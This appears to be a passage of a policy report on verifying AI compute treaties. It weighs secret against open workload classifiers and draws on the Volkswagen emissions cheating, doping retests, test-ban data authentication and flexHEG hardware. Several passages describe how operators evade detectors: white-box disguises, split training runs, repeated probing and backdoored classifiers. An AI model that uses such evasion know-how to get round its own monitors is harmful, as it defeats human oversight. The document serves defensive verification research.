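Fresh random numbers can also protect the readings. Rahman and Tajdari suggest binding telemetry to a nonce, a number used only once, so that an operator can't replay an old recording of permitted work. For example, the verifier could send a new number with each request, and tamper-resistant hardware on the chip would sign the number and the readings together. The number doesn't have to stay secret after the verifier sends it, as long as the operator couldn't have predicted it.

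### Volkswagen and the fixed emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of cheating on a test that was public and fixed. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, driving them through a set schedule of speeds. One US schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, publishing these schedules let independent laboratories repeat the tests fairly, but it also let carmakers recognise the tests.

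Volkswagen's engine software compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known schedules of emissions tests. If they didn't match, it turned down some of the emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It fooled the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on real roads.

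Contag and colleagues analysed 924 versions of the engine software and found a potential cheating function in 406 of them. Some versions from December 2014, after California's regulator had started to investigate, also checked the steering wheel's angle. A Fiat model used a cruder method, a timer. Emissions tests are short, so a car can stay clean for about the length of a test and then change its behaviour without recognising the test. A workload verifier should therefore vary how long it measures as well as when it starts.

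After the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use, according to Bunker's letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (2015). "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," said the EPA's Christopher Grundler, as Good Morning America reported in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. The agency also picked some new cars at random from assembly lines, according to WardsAuto. A secret set of tests can leak if the agency keeps reusing it, but if the agency chooses the cars and conditions afresh each time, knowing its past choices doesn't reveal the next ones.

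Europe added on-road tests with published limits but no fixed route. Traffic, weather and driving style differ from one trip to the next, so a car has no exact schedule to match. The rules are still public law, most recently in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), which sets out test methods for the next emissions standard, Euro 7. In the laboratory, European investigators can also change parts of the standard test and see whether emissions rise without a good technical reason. Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues (2018) describe this protocol, which they applied to 15 vehicles, in *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*.

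Besides being unpredictable, road tests have the advantage of looking like ordinary driving. Software that made a car run cleanly whenever it might be on a road test would have to do so most of the time. Sensors that record constantly would put a data-centre operator in the same position, because the verifier could later examine any part of the recording.

Varying the test showed that the problem extended well beyond Volkswagen. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded a limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Many carmakers had not hidden what they were doing and claimed that legal exemptions allowed it.

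A better test helps only if someone acts on the results. *Manipulating vehicle emissions* reports that a European Parliament investigation blamed both weak test procedures and a failure to enforce the law. Years later, the ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) warned that older diesel cars, including early models built to the Euro 6 standard, still emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road.

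### Testing old recordings with new detectors

Contag and colleagues found the cheating function in Volkswagen engine software dating back to 2009, using an analysis tool they built years later. A verifier that keeps its recordings of AI workloads could likewise check them with detectors built later. To be safe, an evader would need a disguise that defeats every detector anyone might build while the recordings exist.

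Olympic drug testing has used this method for years. Laboratories store athletes' samples and retest them when better tests become available. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that the agency and the International Olympic Committee retested 2,727 stored samples and found 73 violations. The committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Most cases involved anabolic steroids, whose long-lasting traces laboratories found with a test that was not available in 2012.

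The IOC (2017) also selected 1,053 samples from the 2008 Beijing Games for retesting, which had led to 62 sanctions by March 2017. These rates, about 3% for London and 6% for Beijing, don't show how common doping was, because the testers, at least for London, chose samples partly by the risk of doping in particular sports and countries.

New detectors would probably also help with AI workloads, since retraining in Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round raised detection of the hardest disguise from 6% to 100%. A verifier that had stored the earlier recordings could have rescored them with the retrained classifier and found the runs it had missed. It would first have needed examples of the disguise, perhaps from a defector or its own testers, because the retrained classifier did worse on white-box disguises it had not been trained on.

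The verifier should store the raw readings, because a later detector may need features that nobody has thought of. Rahman and Tajdari added features during their experiments, and Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for detecting brief dips needs readings less than a millisecond apart. The storage required depends heavily on the sensor. Nine counters read once a second, at four bytes each, produce about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or 114 terabytes for 100,000 chips. A current probe taking 200,000 two-byte readings a second produces 12.6 terabytes per chip per year, or about 1.3 million terabytes for 100,000 chips. Storing a random 5% of windows would cut that to about 63,000 terabytes.

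If the operator stored the data, the verifier would avoid the expense. Cankaya's design does this and counts a missing or altered record as a failed check. The verifier can then examine old records with newer software, and the operator cannot safely delete evidence that has become incriminating.

Each new detector also adds false alarms. If a verifier tests the same archive with ten detectors, each of which independently flags 1% of permitted runs, about 10% of those runs will set off at least one alarm. An honest operator may struggle to explain a job from eight years ago. A verifier could also keep trying detectors until one flagged the run it wanted to complain about. The verifier should therefore finalize each new detector and measure its false-alarm rate before applying it to the archive. A time limit on retesting would also help. In doping control, the limit was eight years for the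 London samples and is ten years for samples collected since 2015.

The biggest drawback for a treaty is the delay. Officials can take back a medal, but a state that has trained a forbidden model can use and copy it long before anyone finds the evidence. In the earlier example of a model worth $20 billion to the state, a 47.5% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable if detection stops the run before it finishes. If detection comes only after the state has gained the model's full benefit, the chance must be at least 95%.

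## What must the parties to a treaty be allowed to see?

An operator can reasonably insist on seeing the treaty's rules, the measuring equipment and everything that leaves its building. It may not need to see the classifier's parameters if it can test the classifier on permitted work and contest any alarm. No states have negotiated such an arrangement for AI. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where rivals have spent decades working out how to trust an instrument that one side supplies and the other could tamper with.

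### Theft, or a condition of the agreement?

Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access a disaster partly because they have regulators and companies in mind. Their two evaders are a cloud customer that rents chips and controls only its own software, and a chip owner that hides training from an outside regulator. A regulator doesn't need either evader's consent to its methods, just as the US tax agency doesn't ask taxpayers to approve its secret audit score, so a company that had the classifier would probably have stolen it.

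The best argument for extending this view to a treaty is that a verifier can publish a secret classifier later but can't undo a disclosure. Disclosure could greatly reduce detection, which fell as low as 6% for the version that the white-box evader had studied. Hardening might make up for that, but a cautious verifier would keep the parameters secret until someone shows that it does.

The forum post that disputes this view also makes a strong argument, that a treaty needs consent. A state can refuse to sign a treaty that would let a rival attach equipment to some of its most valuable machines. If the state insists on reading the code, a detector that works only while it is secret is useless, however well it performs in tests. As Shannon argued for ciphers, it is also safer to assume that the operator knows everything about the detector, even if that assumption is wrong. The post therefore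 proposes keeping only each audit's schedule and random draws secret.

Rahman and Tajdari's own hardware conditions can all hold while the operator reads the classifier's code. They require readings that the operator can't forge, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that nobody has swapped the classifier for a more lenient one. Their footnote on the absolute worst case describes tampering, in which a developer replaces the regulator's classifier with a backdoored version and also compromises the monitored hardware.

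Whether a state needs to be able to read a detector in order to trust it depends on what the state is worried about. The post assumes that this is always necessary.

### What the operator needs to check

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes two checks that an arms control instrument needs to pass. In certification, the inspected side satisfies itself that the instrument is safe and doesn't store or send sensitive information. In authentication, the inspecting side satisfies itself that the instrument works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it.

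New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, gave the inspected side generous access to the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present. The host also stored it between uses. But these were simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that no nuclear material was present, so letting the host examine them revealed little.

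Of the operator's worries about a workload detector, spying is the easiest to settle without reading the classifier, because the operator can control what leaves the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using simple, open-source devices that all parties have vetted, physically scanning them, completely dismantling a random sample, and agreeing on limits to what they may transmit. Disconnecting the devices from the internet also makes sabotage harder, because the verifier can't easily send a command to many of them at once.

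Limits on what a detector transmits can be very tight. A detector that reports yes or no for every five-second window sends 17,280 bits per chip per day, or 216 megabytes a day for 100,000 chips, which is enough to smuggle out a great deal of source code. A detector that gives one answer a day for the whole facility sends 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes. Even one bit could be harmful if it revealed the wrong thing, such as whether a particular military program was running that day. An operator who can't read the classifier has to rely on other evidence that it tests for what the treaty specifies.

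A state might also fear that a detector is rigged to raise false alarms against it. Reading the parameters gives limited protection against this. An operator with the complete code of the hardened forest that Kimpson tested could have missed its false alarms on prefill, but would have found them quickly by running prefill. Testing can also miss rigging, because a classifier might raise an alarm only in response to a rare signal that no test included.

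The operator therefore also needs a way to contest an alarm, including access to the recording behind it, proof that nobody has altered the recording, and a chance to explain what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. If an alarm leads only to questions, the operator has little need to know how the classifier produced it.

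If the verifier wants to use the score itself as evidence, it should have to show the classifier to a panel that both sides accept. The verifier could give the operator a hash of the classifier before installing it, so that the panel could confirm that the classifier it was shown was the one that was installed. The panel would then run it on the recording again.

### Public rules and private tests

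The legal rule has to be public even if the test for detecting violations is secret. Operators need to know the limit to obey it, and other governments need to know it to judge whether an operator has broken it.

A public limit invites evasion. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari). A developer could try to avoid such a rule by dividing a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations into five runs of 3 × 10²⁵, each at 30% of the limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and compare it to splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting requirements.

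Seferis and Fist would keep the limit public. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, which could link jobs that belong together. Seferis and Fist expect this to be manageable because they assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, so they would count the method as effective if it forced evaders to take three years or more. The method still depends on a classifier to identify which jobs are training.

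A verifier could keep part of this process secret without hiding the rule. For each audit, it might choose a secret level between 5% and 100% of the legal limit and look for links among all jobs above that level. A developer planning to split a run wouldn't know how small to make the pieces. An honest operator could exceed that level without breaking any rule, and would only have to answer some questions.

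By the same reasoning, a classifier's threshold can stay private as long as an alarm only starts an inquiry. If the treaty attached automatic penalties to an alarm, the operator would be legally required to stay below the threshold and would need to know what it was.

### What secrecy costs honest operators

Keeping a test secret can lead honest people to fail it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bank that decides which loan applicants to approve. Applicants can, with effort, change some of their features, such as how many credit cards they hold. The bank expects this, so it sets a demanding standard that creditworthy applicants can meet with some effort but others would find too hard to meet. If the bank keeps the standard secret, applicants have to estimate it from the results of people they know.

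Let *f* be the bank's classifier and *f̂* an applicant's estimate of it. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where the first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real classifier. A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the classifier.

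When a threshold is secret, a small misunderstanding of it can have a large effect. Suppose that applicants with a natural score of 0 or more are creditworthy, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 2, every creditworthy applicant can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose that the threshold is still 2 but secret, and applicants believe it is 1.9. Those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 leave theirs unchanged. If natural scores follow a standard bell curve, this error of 0.1 causes the bank to reject 48% of all applicants, all of them creditworthy.

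Ghalme and colleagues simulated a similar case in which each applicant saw some past decisions. The "price of opacity", the extra error caused by keeping the classifier secret, was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and levelled off at about 30 points after they had seen roughly 100. In a test that combined 20,222 records from a real lending site with simulated behaviour, the extra error was about 9 points at first and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret system turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open system would have approved.

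Honest data-centre operators might adapt in the same way, rescheduling inference or changing how they group users' requests to avoid alarms. If they had to guess what the classifier measured, they might slow their service without preventing any alarms, or make their work look more like training. One applicant in the lending study would have received a loan if she had left her details unchanged, but she changed them after learning from misleading examples and was rejected.

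The case for openness is weaker when evaders can beat the published classifier. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy adds error (a positive "price of opacity") if having to guess at the classifier changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice as large as the open classifier's error rate. If the open classifier is wrong 5% of the time and guessing changes 15% of outcomes, secrecy adds at least 5 percentage points of error. But if the open classifier is wrong 30% of the time, guessing would have to change more than 60% of outcomes for the theorem to apply. When it doesn't apply, secrecy can reduce error. The theorem is therefore least useful for detectors that do badly against informed evaders, which are the ones a verifier would most want to hide.

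The bank also treats wrongly rejecting an applicant and wrongly approving one as equally bad, whereas a verifier might accept many unnecessary inquiries to avoid missing one forbidden model. Even so, the study identifies a drawback of secrecy that detection rates don't measure. A verifier could reduce it by promptly telling operators which of their permitted jobs had caused alarms, though this information would also help evaders.

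### Test-ban stations and authentication without secrecy

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a similar conflict in verifying a treaty to ban nuclear tests. One country, the monitor, would place seismic instruments in another, the host, to detect underground explosions. The host would want to read everything the instruments sent, in case they were also sending intelligence. The monitor would want proof that the host hadn't altered the data. Ordinary encryption would protect the data from forgery but prevent the host from reading it.

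The answer was a method called message authentication without secrecy, which Simmons (1985) describes in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. It uses a cipher with two keys, one that only encrypts and one that only decrypts:

1. The station takes a reading, say 48 bits long, and adds 16 zeros.
2. It encrypts all 64 bits with a key that the host doesn't have.
3. The host decrypts the message with the other key, confirms that it contains only the reading and the zeros, and sends the encrypted version on.
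4. The monitor decrypts it and checks for the zeros.

If a host made up an encrypted message, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zero bits would be 1 in 65,536. Requiring more zeros would make the chance smaller. Simmons also showed that the authenticating part of a message can carry hidden information, so the host has to examine the method as well as the messages.

The monitor might also be dishonest and could invent evidence of a forbidden test. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, dealt with this by linking several authentication channels, with each party contributing its own. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude, and an outside arbiter can confirm that the data are genuine. None of the data has to be secret from anyone. A Sandia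 paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, later recommended public-key authentication for the treaty's international network of stations.

A workload verifier could treat its sensor readings the same way. An operator trying to evade detection would learn little from reading them, since it can put similar sensors on its own chips. The verifier could then run the classifier in its own country. The operator could rule out spying by inspecting the probe and every message it sent, without seeing the classifier, and if accused, it could use the authenticated readings in its defense. Much of the pressure to disclose the classifier comes from designs that install it on the operator's machines.

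But chip readings may reveal more confidential information than seismic ones. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which magnetic measurements of a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the chip was running. An operator might therefore refuse to let detailed readings of electrical current leave the building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a possible compromise called a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and runs its own computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls all communication with the outside. A classifier could run there without the operator reading it, and only its answers would leave. The operator's own AI chips would be a riskier place to hide a classifier. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the hardware security features of Intel and AMD chips.

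### Warhead inspections

Inspections of nuclear warheads before dismantlement pose the opposite problem, because the host has the main secret. It wants to prove that an object is a real warhead without revealing the design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an information barrier, which is a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

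In one approach, inspectors compare each object with a template, a warhead they already know to be genuine. They might obtain the template by visiting a randomly chosen launch site unannounced and picking a missile at random. Every real warhead must also pass the comparison, so that an honest host is never accused of cheating.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that the host must make sure the barrier itself leaks nothing, and the inspector must make sure it contains no hidden function that falsifies the result. The paper's design reduces this problem by recording less. The inspector receives a few particle counts instead of a full spectrum, and the process no longer depends on digital hardware that both sides would have to authenticate.

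These inspections are a precedent for open equipment and protected data, but only a weak one for publishing a classifier. The barrier hides the host's warhead from the inspector, but the host knows how the comparison works and what a real warhead contains. This is acceptable because knowing the test doesn't make it easy to build a convincing fake. Arms control therefore shows that states can accept an open test when knowing it does little to help a state cheat, but not that they would refuse a secret one.

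Arms control also favours simple tests. Vavrek and colleagues use a standard statistical formula to compare a detector's output before and after the host has handled it. They note that machine learning might do better, but that the formula may be easier to negotiate into a treaty. Negotiators could similarly write the rhythm-tracking formula for a facility's power meter into an annex and have their own experts check it. They would learn much less from the printed parameters of a forest of 400 decision trees.

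### Chips that everyone can audit

The most fully developed proposal for an open verification device on AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues say the design must be "fully open source and auditable" for all parties to trust it.

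Publishing the design should weaken a flexHEG less than it would weaken a power classifier. The flexHEG's processor checks the work directly instead of inferring it from physical traces, so an operator who knew the design would still need to break the hardware or exploit a flaw in the rules. The secret the device must protect is a private key, which it erases if it detects tampering. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, but nobody has yet built a flexHEG secure enough for rival states to rely on. A power classifier is attractive partly because it could work with existing chips.

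Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that even a published design could contain a deliberate weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency put such weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the device together and justify each choice to one another. The states would also have to check that factories followed the design. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

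States that can't work together could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two outputs differed. The same check would not work if each side supplied a secret classifier that it trusted, because no shared specification determines the right answer for every window, so two honestly built classifiers can disagree. If an alarm required both classifiers to flag a window, the operator could supply one that never flagged anything. Letting either classifier raise an alarm alone would still require the operator to trust the verifier's.

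### Sharing part of the classifier

Between full disclosure and complete secrecy, the verifier has several options:

| What the verifier discloses | What the operator gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The full classifier, to the treaty parties only | It can inspect the code | Secrecy from the state under inspection, and most outside review |
| Each classifier after its retirement | It can check past alarms | Some secrecy for later versions, and any check before an alarm |
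| Results of supervised tests | It learns how often permitted work causes alarms | A little information with each test, and any assurance about untested cases |
| A list of possible classifiers, but not the one in use | It knows the range of tests it may face | Secrecy for every method on the list |

Disclosing the classifier only to the parties works badly for a treaty between rivals, because it gives the classifier to the state that the verifier is trying to catch and withholds it from the independent researchers who might find its flaws. Limited disclosure makes more sense if both governments mainly want to stop private companies from training forbidden models, and each trusts the other not to pass the classifier on.

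Publishing a classifier after its retirement lets outsiders examine old accusations, but the next version will probably resemble it. Publication could also mislead honest operators. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier counts *γ* times as much as the one that followed it (0 < *γ* < 1). In some cases, the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes is about 1/(1 − *γ*) times what it would be if it revealed the current classifier, or about ten times for *γ* = 0.9.

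Shao and colleagues are warning about the worst case, not forecasting it. They assume that some classifier would make no mistakes even if it were public, and no workload classifier has met that standard. Their result suggests that a verifier that publishes old versions of its classifier should also tell operators which changes affect permitted work.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study the last option in the table, where the decision-maker publishes a set of possible classifiers and privately chooses one. They assume that people are cautious and adapt only if they can satisfy every classifier in the set. Hiding only the threshold within a known range then has little effect, because a cautious person aims for the strictest value. Hiding which features count can have a larger effect. This option is attractive for a treaty because a cautious evader would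 have to beat every classifier in the set, while honest operators would face false alarms only from the one in use.

A bolder evader would beat as many in the set as it could and gamble on the rest. Honest operators may also face higher costs, since the cost of being certain to pass never falls as the set grows. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that moderate ambiguity works best. They also give a regulator the power to limit the ambiguity, but here the treaty itself would have to set that limit.

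Supervised testing is the most promising option if the operator mainly fears false accusations. The verifier would run the classifier on permitted jobs in front of both sides, without revealing its parameters. If the classifier flagged none of 299 independent runs, the operator could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for such runs was below 1%. But an evader could also learn a lot from 299 results, since 355 well-chosen tests are enough to find a low-effort way past some simple detectors.

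The verifier can limit the leak by letting a neutral body choose the jobs and by announcing only how many it flagged. A list of 299 yes-or-no results can carry up to 299 bits of information, whereas the total carries at most about 8. The operator would have to accept not knowing which of its jobs were flagged, which makes flags harder to avoid.

In return, the verifier could ask for temporary access to the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this would make it more feasible to classify workloads from measurements such as power, because the verifier would then have correctly labelled recordings of the operator's real work. Supervised tests would be a natural time to give this access. The verifier could use the recordings to reduce false alarms, but the operator would have to reveal some of its code to get that protection, and it still couldn't read the classifier.
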